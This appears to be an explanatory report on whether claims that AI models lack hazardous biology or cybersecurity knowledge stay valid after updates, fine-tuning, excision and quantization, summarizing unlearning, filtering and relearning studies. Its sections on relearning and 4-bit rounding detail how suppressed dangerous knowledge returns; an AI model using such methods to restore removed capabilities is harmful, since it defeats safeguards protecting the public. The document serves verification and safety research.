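# Keeping capability-removal claims valid across model updates, fine-tuned variants and successors

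## What does a capability-removal claim cover?

A capability-removal claim, or removal claim, is a developer's statement that an AI model lacks a named dangerous capability, either because the developer removed it or because the model never learned it. The capability is typically knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A verifier, such as a government institute or an outside auditor, may then test the model and issue a finding, called the removal verdict.

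Suppose a verifier tests a model in March, finds that it does no better than guessing on questions about bioweapons, and passes it. In June the developer still sells a product under the same name, but the product now runs on different weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up a model). Nobody has lied, and the March verdict is still true of the March weights, but customers can no longer use those weights. The verifier tested one artifact, which consists of an exact set of weights and the configuration in which the developer serves it, meaning the numerical precision, the tools the model can call and the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation).

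### Safety cases and inability arguments

Developers make removal claims to argue that a model is safe to deploy. Other industries have an established form for such arguments, the safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which gives the standard definition: a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The engineers responsible maintain the document from the start of development until they decommission the system. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, reduce it to a precise claim, some evidence, and an argument linking them.

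*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to advanced AI. Its version is an argument that the probability of a catastrophe stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%, in a specific setting and deployment window. If the window were extended, regulators would have to assess the system again.

The simplest argument a safety case can contain is an inability argument: the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets the standard that the model must not be capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, add that the inability must hold "even absent any safeguards". This separates an inability argument from a control argument (the system cannot do it given the safeguards in place) and a trustworthiness argument (the system could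 do it but reliably won't).

Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks shows how indirect the evidence for such a claim is. It starts from a risk model, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Evaluators can't observe that safely or cheaply, so they substitute proxy tasks, such as hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find. They set the pass mark by how well people of different skill levels do on these tasks, and then run the model. Evaluators have to justify each substitution separately, and Goemans and colleagues note that those under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model happens to be bad at.

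Clymer and colleagues also list the premise that the model will stay incapable even as it and its copies "learn or are modified during the deployment window". A one-off test cannot establish this. They say a developer can support it either by continuing to measure capabilities after deployment, which requires secure weights, or by forecasting capabilities and showing a comfortable margin of safety.

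They also classify unlearning as a control argument rather than an inability argument. In their sketch, a developer erases knowledge about bioweapons and then continuously verifies that the model has not reacquired it. An inability argument must hold even if the weights are released publicly and every restriction is removed, whereas a control argument assumes that the developer keeps the weights secure. A removal claim can rely on the developer's continuing control if customers reach the model only through the developer's servers, but not if they can download it.

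### Three ways to remove a capability

Data filtering removes hazardous text from the training data before training begins. The developer has to decide in advance which documents count as hazardous, and the model learns from any that the filter misses. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the main study of the method, reports that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had already noted in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users may put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further.

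Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it until it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. The method of Li and colleagues, CUT, works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its output. They record the activations for a prompt that casts the model as a novice in, say, penetration testing, subtract the activations for a prompt that casts it as an expert, and treat the difference, h, as a direction that represents not knowing. Training then minimizes

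L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where, for a hazardous text x and an ordinary text y,

L_forget = ‖new(x) − (old(x) + c·h)‖² and L_retain = ‖new(y) − old(y)‖².

Here "old" and "new" stand for the activations of the original and the updated model, averaged over many texts, and c and α are constants the developer tunes. The first term pushes the model towards the novice on hazardous text, and the second keeps it close to the original on all other text. Li and colleagues found that updating three adjacent layers of the network was enough.

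Excision concentrates hazardous knowledge in separate parts of a network so that the developer can delete those parts. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the mechanism, which masks gradients, the corrections to the weights computed from each training example, so that examples of one kind can change only one region. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) sets aside 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for the knowledge to be deleted. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Both hazardous and general text update the router. Otherwise, hazardous text updates only the experts designated for hazardous knowledge, and general text updates only the original experts, with the designated experts switched off while the model processes it.

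### Absent or suppressed

A model may score low on a test after any of these procedures because the knowledge is absent or because it is suppressed. If it is absent, nothing in the weights encodes it, and someone would have to supply the facts again. Suppressed knowledge is still encoded in the weights, but training has stopped the model from using it to answer. The distinction matters for any later changes to the model, because further training can bring back suppressed knowledge without supplying any of the missing facts.

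Li and colleagues checked their unlearned models for suppressed knowledge. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on half the questions to read the right answer from the model's activations, then tested it on the other half. At every layer it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack that searches for text that will force out an answer. Against the original Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter chat model, the attack worked in fewer than 50 steps. Against the unlearned version, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one high-end chip. This is decent evidence against the shallowest sort of suppression, in which a model keeps the knowledge but doesn't output it. But the attack covered only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and Li and colleagues concede that CUT, their unlearning method,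 does not stop people who have the weights from teaching the model the material again.

Filtering gives the best grounds for expecting a capability to be absent, since the model saw only the hazardous text that the filter missed. Unlearning gives the weakest, because it leaves most of the network unchanged. For excision, the strength of the grounds depends on how well the routing worked. In the mixture-of-experts method, the original experts already have some hazardous knowledge when the procedure starts, and the method relies on that knowledge decaying during general training. The decay may be only partial, so a verifier would want to measure how much remains after the deletion.

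### What the usual test measures

Most published removal results use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test that Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the biology and cybersecurity parts to evaluate its unlearning method, and one of its two models is Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues also used.

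Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The scoring procedure takes the option the model rates most probable, so a model can't avoid a score by refusing to answer. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores on the neighbouring subjects of virology and computer security fell sharply.

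Li and colleagues call these results near random, which is accurate for cybersecurity but a little generous for biology. With 1,520 questions, guessing has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so 29.3% is almost four standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have gained some of that excess by ruling out implausible options without knowing the subject. A score far below 25% would also be a warning, since a model can consistently avoid right answers only if something in it identifies them.

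Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the truly hazardous material, and had experts remove anything sensitive, to avoid publishing a weapons manual. The scores are therefore a proxy for real-world danger, not a measure of it. A model that does badly probably lacks knowledge it would need to help an attacker. A model that does well may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order, and a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a novice using the model would get further in a laboratory. The one check on the proxy uses 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld as too sensitive to release. Their models scored about the same on those as on the public set, both before and after unlearning, which supports the proxy for nearby knowledge of the same type, in the same format.

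### Raw and elicited scores

A raw score is a model's result as delivered, with no further training. An elicited score is its result after a fixed, stated amount of effort to draw out the capability. A model might score 27% raw and 60% after a day of fine-tuning, and both numbers would be correct.

Goemans and colleagues treat too little elicitation as a main way an inability argument can fail. Under the most demanding standard they describe, evaluators vary the prompts, give the model tools, build software around it that lets it work in steps, and fine-tune it on relevant data, until further effort brings little improvement. The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker in the risk model, with less needed for an amateur than for an intelligence service. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on worked examples of the task, as the gold standard,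 but acknowledge that it can fail if there is too little data or the optimization is poor. Buhl and colleagues list correct elicitation among the open problems.

A verifier who fine-tunes a model to test a removal claim can end up teaching it the subject, because a model fine-tuned on enough virology will pass a virology exam whether or not it knew any before. An elicited score therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount and kind of training used to get it. The score is more informative when compared with that of a model that never learned the subject and has gone through the same training.

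### The claim in full

With these pieces a removal claim can take a form that a verifier can check:

**Artifact A, in configuration C, scores at most t on test T after elicitation effort B.**

Strictly, the configuration is part of the artifact, but the sentence lists it separately because developers often change the settings without changing the weights. For the Zephyr result, A is Zephyr-7B after CUT, C is a four-option question with no worked examples and no tools, T is the biology part of WMDP, t is any value from 29.3% upwards, and B is zero. This result does not establish how the same model would perform with a search engine, or after a week of training on virology papers.

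| Part of the claim | What the verdict leaves open | Changes that break it |
|---|---|---|
| A, the weights | Any other weights, including earlier and later ones under the same product name | An update; a customer's fine-tune; compression that deletes weights; a successor model |
| C, the configuration | The same weights under other settings | Compression to lower numerical precision; new tools, such as web search; a new system prompt |
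| T, the test | Hazardous knowledge that the questions miss | A newly recognized threat; test questions leaking into training data |
| t, the threshold | Whether a score below t is harmless | New evidence about how much partial help is worth to an attacker |
| B, the effort | What a richer or more patient attacker could draw out | Better elicitation methods; cheaper training; theft or release of the weights |

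A change to the model can invalidate the claim without restoring the capability. The updated weights may still lack it, but the verifier has no finding about them.

The first two rows list things that somebody does to the model. The other three can change while the model stays the same, so a verdict can become outdated even for a frozen model. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that holds a private collection of software vulnerabilities and can fine-tune on better data than any evaluator has. They recommend a conservative threshold (a low t in the terms used here) and a written protocol for revising the safety case when the threat changes. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep investigating and to revoke a certificate when the evidence no longer supports it. Revoking a certificate achieves much less for a downloadable model, since nobody can recall the copies.

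### Removal is different from safeguards

Anthropic's September 2026 release shows why a capability-removal claim has to specify whether it concerns a model's weights or the safeguards around them. The *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

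Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, so it deploys Fable 5.1 behind safeguards. This is a control argument about biology, not a removal claim, and a test of Fable 5.1's safeguards applies only to Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had instead removed the knowledge from the shared weights, a verifier could have tested those weights with the safeguards off, and the result would have applied to both products.

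Testing through the product can make it hard to tell the two apart. When Anthropic launched the previous pair in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer queries on some topics. An outside verifier who put hazardous questions to Fable 5 might therefore have been testing Opus 4.8. Scores on ordinary benchmarks also differ between configurations. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, TechSpot reported Anthropic's own figures of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1.

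Even the label "Mythos 5.1" doesn't fully specify the configuration. Anthropic describes it as having more permissive safeguards in the card's summary, but as having none in the section on how it ran the evaluations. A removal claim would need to specify which configuration it covers and give a date or version for any safeguards it relied on, because safeguards can change while the product name stays the same. Anthropic (2026) refers to a "prior version of these safeguards" in the changelog to its card for the June pair. After that revision, a verdict on the safeguards would have needed a new test, but a verdict on the weights with the safeguards off would still have been valid.

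## Does ordinary further training bring removed knowledge back?

Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after a verifier has tested it, so that it follows instructions better or suits a particular customer. The data usually has nothing to do with weapons, but this training still tends to bring back most of a capability removed by unlearning. Excision resists this better, though not as well as its headline result suggests. Data filtering has the best record, but the evidence comes from fairly small models.

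Relearning is the return of removed knowledge through later training. Benign fine-tuning is further training on ordinary data by someone who isn't trying to restore that knowledge. The literature also uses "benign relearning" more loosely, to mean relearning from harmless text, even if an attacker chose that text to restore the knowledge.

### The 2024 experiments

Hu, Fu and colleagues found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text can restore hazardous knowledge that the text doesn't contain. They first made two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, unlearn the biology and cybersecurity texts that accompany the WMDP benchmark. One method was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the hazardous text less probable. They then picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model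 write paragraphs of general background. After making sure that no paragraph directly answered a test question, they fine-tuned the unlearned models on these paragraphs.

They tested the models on 70 WMDP questions, removing the four options so that the models had to write an answer, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. In one case, gradient ascent had lowered the average score to 1.27, and training on the background paragraphs raised it to 6.2. They got similar results when they did the unlearning with LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the main weights unchanged. The original Zephyr scored 5.92, three unlearning methods lowered that to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

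Hu and colleagues also ran a toy experiment that suggests how this can happen. They trained a model on strings of common English first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn those strings. Next they fine-tuned it on the same strings cut off at "Anthony", so it never saw "Mark" during relearning. The model produced the pair again 100% of the time when it had appeared seven times in the original strings, 23% of the time when it had appeared three times, and never when it had appeared once. Unlearning had made each name improbable without breaking the link between them, so once the model relearned "Anthony", it could produce "Mark" as well.

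Those attacks deliberately used hand-picked text, so they don't show what a routine update would do. In a test closer to a routine update, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned models scored under 20% on the biology part of WMDP, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often gave no answer. After 1,000 steps they scored between 65.7% and 72.7%, compared with 66.3% and 71.0% for the two original models. In most cases 100 steps were enough to bring the knowledge back. The fine-tuning took about 20 minutes on one data-centre chip.

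A random sample of the web contains some biology, but 100 training steps on it could hardly teach a model to pass a specialist exam. Doshi and Cooper Stickland conclude that the unlearning methods had taught the models a filter that blocks answers and had left the information in the weights, which is suppression in the terms used earlier.

### Does the topic of the new data matter?

Early results gave some support to the idea that developers can avoid restoring removed knowledge by keeping update data far from the hazardous subject. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with names, English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, while a list of women's names did so 20% of the time and gibberish 9%. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, sorted relearning texts into three tiers by how close they were to the forgotten topic, and the closest tier restored the most.

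Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the benchmark exaggerated the advantage of on-topic text. Its tiers differed in size, and each model trained for a fixed number of passes, so models trained on larger tiers received more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single reading at the end can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every tier the same number of updates and took the best score during training, most of that advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter part of the benchmark, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as passages about Harry Potter.

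They argue that the main driver is syntactic similarity, meaning that the new text has the same sentence structure as the forgotten text. They measure it by edit distance:

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, and |s| is the length of a string. The words "cat" and "cart" differ by one insertion and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75.

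Their main experiment uses TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They started with a Llama-2-7B model that had learned the whole set, made it unlearn ten of the authors, and checked whether it would still give those authors' full names. They compared two sets of relearning data:

- Questions about other facts in the lives of the same ten authors, such as where they were born. These contain the very names that the model was supposed to forget, but their similarity to the test questions is only 0.2349.
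- Questions asking for the full names of different authors. These have a similarity of 0.4513 and say nothing about the ten.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on questions about the same authors restored nothing, even after many updates, while training on questions about other authors restored the forgotten names after a few. Training on questions about other authors also restored the names more effectively when two other unlearning methods were used.

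Yoon and colleagues explain this by splitting each answer into a template ("The full name of the author born in Kuwait City is ...") and a keyword (the name). They measured the model's loss on each part, where a higher loss means the model assigns the words a lower probability. The ratio of template loss to keyword loss rose throughout unlearning. The training had mostly taught the model to avoid the template, because it recurred in many answers. Fine-tuning on questions with the same form restores the template, and the model can then produce the name again. The "Anthony Mark" result also fits this explanation, since the lead-in was enough to bring back the rest.

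The explanation also suggests a remedy. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions before unlearning, which lowered their similarity to the relearning set from 0.4513 to 0.2241. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, training on the relearning set no longer brought the names back. A developer can use paraphrases when it does the unlearning, but this method can't repair a model it has already released.

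Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reach a related conclusion about safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They split the effect of later fine-tuning into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which pushes back against whatever the model learned before. In the simplest version of their theory the rebound is

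−p · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) · Σ bᵢ²

where p is the probability of a safe answer, aᵢ are the model's probabilities for the next word given that the answer will turn out safe, and bᵢ are the same given that it won't. The sum Σ aᵢ² is large when the model has learned to be safe in a few stock phrases, so narrow safety training rebounds harder. Refusing to answer isn't the same as lacking the knowledge, so this is only an analogy. But it points the same way as the paraphrasing result: training on varied text is harder to undo.

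The evidence on syntax is weaker for hazardous knowledge than for invented authors. The WMDP texts for unlearning are scientific articles, which have no fixed question form. Yoon and colleagues took a passage about two enzymes from a biochemistry review, replaced the informative words with nonsense, and fine-tuned an unlearned model on the result. After about 24 steps, the model answered five questions about the original passage almost as well as before unlearning. But the nonsense version still named one of the enzymes, so it kept some of the topic as well as the form. BLUR's WMDP tiers don't separate the effects of topic and form either, because the on-topic text is also closer in form (similarity is 0.2244 for the nearest tier, then 0.2059 and 0.1771).

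Topic may therefore still play some part, but the experiments show that off-topic data is not necessarily safe. Yoon and colleagues point out that companies that fine-tune models for customers might screen the customers' data by topic, which would let through harmless-looking data with the wrong structure. There is also no known similarity score below which an update is safe, so developers have to test the updated model to know whether the update restored the knowledge.

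### How RMU hides knowledge

The most informative recent test uses RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, as its main point of comparison. RMU also comes from Li and colleagues, and its loss has the same two parts as that of their other method, CUT. Only the first part differs. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write it, apart from a constant weight, as

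‖z(x) − c·u‖²

where z(x) stands for the model's activations on a hazardous text at one chosen layer, u is a random vector that stays fixed, and c sets its size. This term trains the model to turn every hazardous passage into the same meaningless vector, so the later layers have nothing to work with.

Dang and colleagues compare this to planting a backdoor. The model learns to link certain words with the random vector, and one of those words in a harmless question can then spoil the answer. They conclude that unlearning methods "hide rather than erase" the knowledge. RMU needs to change only a few layers. In the experiments described next, it altered three layers out of 40 in two of the models. Later training only has to undo the diversion in those three layers for the rest of the network to work as before.

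That can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of the methods that adjusted every weight in the model lost their effect just as badly in the same experiments.

### Moving knowledge into experts and cutting them out

In October 2026, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, which describes a four-stage excision method called REX. They tested it on three open mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4.

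1. **Copy.** The researchers count how often the router sends hazardous text and general text to each expert. In every layer they copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two counts, and turn down the originals of those eight to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their former strength.
2. **Relocate.** They train the model with the masking described earlier, using the copies as the designated experts. Two penalties on the router steer hazardous text towards the copies and general text away from them.
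3. **Cut and clean.** They delete the copies. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the rest of the network, so they apply a light round of RMU.
4. **Recombine, update, cut again.** They put the copies back, run ordinary instruction training on the full model, and delete the copies once more before release.

The knowledge does move. When the researchers put the copies back into the cleaned Qwen3.5, its score on the biology part of WMDP rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. Intern-S2 scored 79.4% after relocation, and deleting the copies lowered its score to 64.3%. As a control, the researchers instead deleted the same number of original experts at random, which left the score at 78.9%.

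Excision also lowered Qwen3.5's score on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 86.9% to 66.9%. Its average on the other subjects fell by less than three points.

To test persistence, the researchers further trained the models produced by REX and nine unlearning methods on the same 250 million tokens (word fragments) of instruction data, with the life-science subsets removed. They excluded any method that had wrecked the model's general ability. Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2% on WMDP biology. RMU had lowered that score to 44.1%, and the further training raised it to 78.3%. The REX model's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%.

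The researchers also trained the original model on the same data, and its score rose only from 83.2% to 84.0%. So it learned very little biology from the data, which suggests that the 34-point rise in the RMU model was mostly knowledge coming back. The control is imperfect because a model that already scores 83% has less left to learn. A model never trained on the subject would have been a better control.

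A low score before the update did not predict a low score after it, so a verifier who compared only the scores from before the update could choose the wrong model. On Gemma 4, gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on hazardous text with normal training on ordinary text, started at 28.6%, lower than REX at 33.6%. After the update, the gradient-difference model scored 77.4% and the REX model 41.3%.

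### How much of the removal survives

The researchers summarize persistence with a figure they call the kept share:

kept share = (original − after) / (original − before)

"Original" is the score before removal, "before" is the score after removal but before further training, and "after" is the score after further training. A kept share of 100% means the further training restored nothing, and 0% means it restored everything.

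For RMU on Qwen3.5 this gives (83.2 − 78.3) / (83.2 − 44.1) = 4.9 / 39.1, or about 13%. For REX it gives (83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 40.4 / 50.8, or about 80%.

The kept share can be high even when a method removed little to begin with. NPO, another unlearning method, lowered Qwen3.5's score only from 83.2% to 76.4%, and the score after the update was 76.0%. Its kept share is therefore 7.2 / 6.8, or 106%, although the model still had nearly all of the knowledge. The kept share means little without the scores, so this table for WMDP biology gives both. The kept shares are calculated from the study's scores.

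| Model and original score | RMU, then update | REX: update the full model, then cut | REX: cut, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 83.2% | 44.1% to 78.3% (keeps 13%) | 32.4% to 42.8% (keeps 80%) | 32.4% to 63.0% (keeps 40%) |
| Intern-S2, 83.4% | 37.4% to 82.0% (keeps 3%) | 29.6% to 55.0% (keeps 53%) | 29.6% to 64.6% (keeps 35%) |
| Gemma 4, 78.9% | 29.2% to 60.8% (keeps 36%) | 33.6% to 41.3% (keeps 83%) | 33.6% to 55.7% (keeps 51%) |

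REX's result was weakest on Intern-S2, where the model ended at 55.0%. That is far better than RMU's 82.0% but about 30 points above guessing. A developer's claim that the model scores at most 35% would have been true before the update but false after it.

The cybersecurity results were all milder. On Qwen3.5, where the original model scored 57.6%, the update raised the RMU model's score from 27.5% to 40.6% and left the REX model's at about 27%. These runs are harder to interpret because the researchers removed life science from the instruction data but describe no similar step for computing, so some of the rise may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

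### The order of cutting and updating

The headline figure for REX depends on the order of the steps. The researchers put the hazardous experts back, trained the full model, and then removed the experts again. During training, the router sent anything related to the hazardous subject to those experts, so most of the relevant changes occurred in them and were lost when they were removed. Only someone who has the experts can do this. A person who downloads the public model, or a customer who fine-tunes it, starts from the version without them.

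The paper's abstract says that the excised model keeps its removal "under subsequent fine-tuning", which is easy to misread as a claim about someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it directly. The relevant test for a downloadable model is an ablation (a comparison that leaves out a step to see what it contributes) in which researchers fine-tuned the excised model directly on the same instruction data. After this fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 63.0% and kept 40% of the removal, compared with 80% under the headline procedure (last column of the table). On all three models, the score after direct fine-tuning was still lower than the score of any unlearning method after the update.

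Ordinary training seems to have undone the RMU cleanup almost exactly on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, while leaving the effect of the excision in place. In another row of the same ablation, with the experts cut out and no cleanup, Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% and Intern-S2 scored 64.3%. After the cleanup and then direct fine-tuning, they scored 63.0% and 64.6%. Gemma 4 fits this pattern less well, since it scored 70.2% without the cleanup and 55.7% after cleanup and fine-tuning. The pattern could be partly a coincidence, because the researchers didn't fine-tune a model that had gone through excision alone. If it holds, the deleted experts accounted for about 20 of the 51 points that REX removed from Qwen3.5, and the familiar kind of suppression accounted for the other 30 or so.

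None of these runs used hazardous data. An outsider who wanted the knowledge back would train on text about the subject, and the study doesn't measure how quickly that would work on an excised model. The study also tests only one round of updating, on data that excluded life science. A developer whose model had just lost 20 points in biology and health would have a good commercial reason to include life science data.

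Even for the developer's own updates, REX's better figures apply only if the developer keeps a full model with the hazardous knowledge intact and starts each update from it. On Qwen3.5, that full model scored 81.7% after the update. The better figures no longer apply if the developer loses the experts, or if a team fine-tunes the public version because it is easier to get. A verifier who wants to rely on those figures would have to know which model the update started from as well as the new model's score.

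### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

If unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights, the alternative is to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* tests this by filtering the training data. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and were kept without further checks. In the simplest version, the researchers removed all the rest, 8.42% of the documents in the main training run.

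That version also removes a lot of harmless biology. A second version sent the flagged documents from the final stage of training to a classifier, a small model trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology. This nearly halved the share of documents removed at that stage, from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on text related to biological threats, a much harder test than fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers report that filtering lasted more than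 ten times as long as some of the strongest of these safeguards, including circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text.

Training on 250 million tokens without any life-science subsets restored nearly everything RMU had removed from Qwen3.5, while 300 million tokens on the hazardous subject itself did not do the same for the filtered model. If a filtered model can withstand that, ordinary updates should have little effect, since it has little suppressed knowledge to recover. But the two models are very different. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP biology, whereas Qwen3.5 scored 83.2%. A larger model may learn more from the documents a filter misses, and may learn faster from an attacker's training data.

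Filtering also covers only the training data it is applied to. The researchers filtered the data for the final stage of training as well as the main run, and the data for every later update would need filtering for the same reason. A developer who filters the original data and then fine-tunes on an unfiltered collection of virology papers is teaching the model the subject for the first time. A filtered model can also still use hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt.

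Two other methods try to get a similar result without discarding the data. SGTM (selective gradient masking), the excision method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applies its masks throughout the original training run. GRAM, published by Roland and colleagues in 2026, uses a modular design so that a developer can control access to capabilities the model learned during pretraining. Both have to be in place from the start of training. REX's main advantage over them is that it can be used on a model that already exists.

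The REX researchers tried SGTM's masking rule on its own inside their expanded version of Intern-S2. After they deleted the new experts, and before any cleanup, the model scored 68.4% on WMDP biology, compared with 64.3% after the full REX procedure. This is weak evidence of how well SGTM works when used as its designers intended, because Intern-S2's original experts had learned the material long before the masking began. The researchers didn't put SGTM or GRAM through the 250 million tokens of further training, so we can't tell from this study which approach would last longest. Another proposed way to make removal last is to train a new model on the outputs of a cleaned one.

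### Is a recovered test score a recovered capability?

The rise from 44.1% to 78.3% might overstate how much usable knowledge came back, because the REX study measured hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. Picking the right answer out of four shows much less ability than helping someone make a weapon would. Hu and colleagues found it easy to restore multiple-choice performance in a model unlearned with RMU, but they couldn't get the same model to complete sentences on the subject.

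The evidence is less reassuring for gradient ascent and similar methods. Hu and colleagues scored written answers rather than multiple-choice ones, and relearning brought the scores most of the way back to those of the original model. GPT-4 did the grading, and a fluent answer with a crucial mistake could still have scored well. But these models had been producing near-gibberish, and after relearning they wrote relevant answers to questions whose answers weren't in the relearning text, so they had recovered more than the ability to take tests.

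The objection also matters less for a removal claim than it first appears, because a developer who cites a low WMDP score as evidence of removal can't dismiss the same test when the score goes back up. The developer then no longer has evidence that the updated model can't help an attacker, though the higher score doesn't show that the model is dangerous. To keep claiming that the model can't help, the developer needs a harder test than WMDP.

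## Can a change that involves no training break the claim?

A developer can change the model it serves without further training by storing the weights at lower precision, connecting the model to a search engine, or using more computation for each answer. Lower precision can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, and a search engine can supply knowledge that the model never had.

### What 4-bit storage brought back

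Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. An 8-bit format allows 256 values for a weight, and a 4-bit format allows 16. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that this rounding can undo unlearning (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*).

They used two 7-billion-parameter models, one fine-tuned on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels and a related fan wiki. They made the models unlearn some of the news articles and all of the novels, using either gradient ascent or NPO, which treats the unwanted text as examples of bad answers. They ran each method alone and with one of two additions that protect the model's other abilities, either extra training on text the model should keep or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on that text. Then they quantized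 the unlearned models.

With the protective additions, the unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. At 8 bits they behaved much as at full precision. The table gives the Harry Potter results, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the book.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
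| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained on the fan wiki only | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, extra training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, extra training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Quantization damages the original model too, so a fair comparison uses the original at the same precision. Gradient ascent with the drift penalty scored 75.6, which is 89% of the original's 85.3. Gradient ascent with no protection still scored zero at 4 bits, but only because it had also destroyed the model's other abilities.

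Zhang and colleagues also tried two other 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors. On the news articles, these restored about as much of the removed content as simple rounding did. RMU's score on the novels rose from 14.2 at full precision to 50.5 at 4 bits. That result is hard to interpret because the full-precision RMU model scored zero on the fan-wiki questions it was supposed to keep answering.

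### Why rounding undoes small changes

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, set out the arithmetic. Quantization divides the range of the weights into equal steps and assigns each weight w to a numbered bucket:

bucket = round((w − w_min) / Δ), where Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

Here w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest weights, N is the number of bits, and Δ is the step. Suppose the weights range from −1 to 1 and unlearning moves one of them from 0.30 to 0.31.

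- **At 4 bits** the step is 2/16 = 0.125. The two values give 1.30/0.125 = 10.4 and 1.31/0.125 = 10.48. Both round to bucket 10, so the change vanishes.
- **At 8 bits** the step is 2/256, or about 0.0078. The two values give 166.4 and 167.68, which round to buckets 166 and 168, so the change survives.

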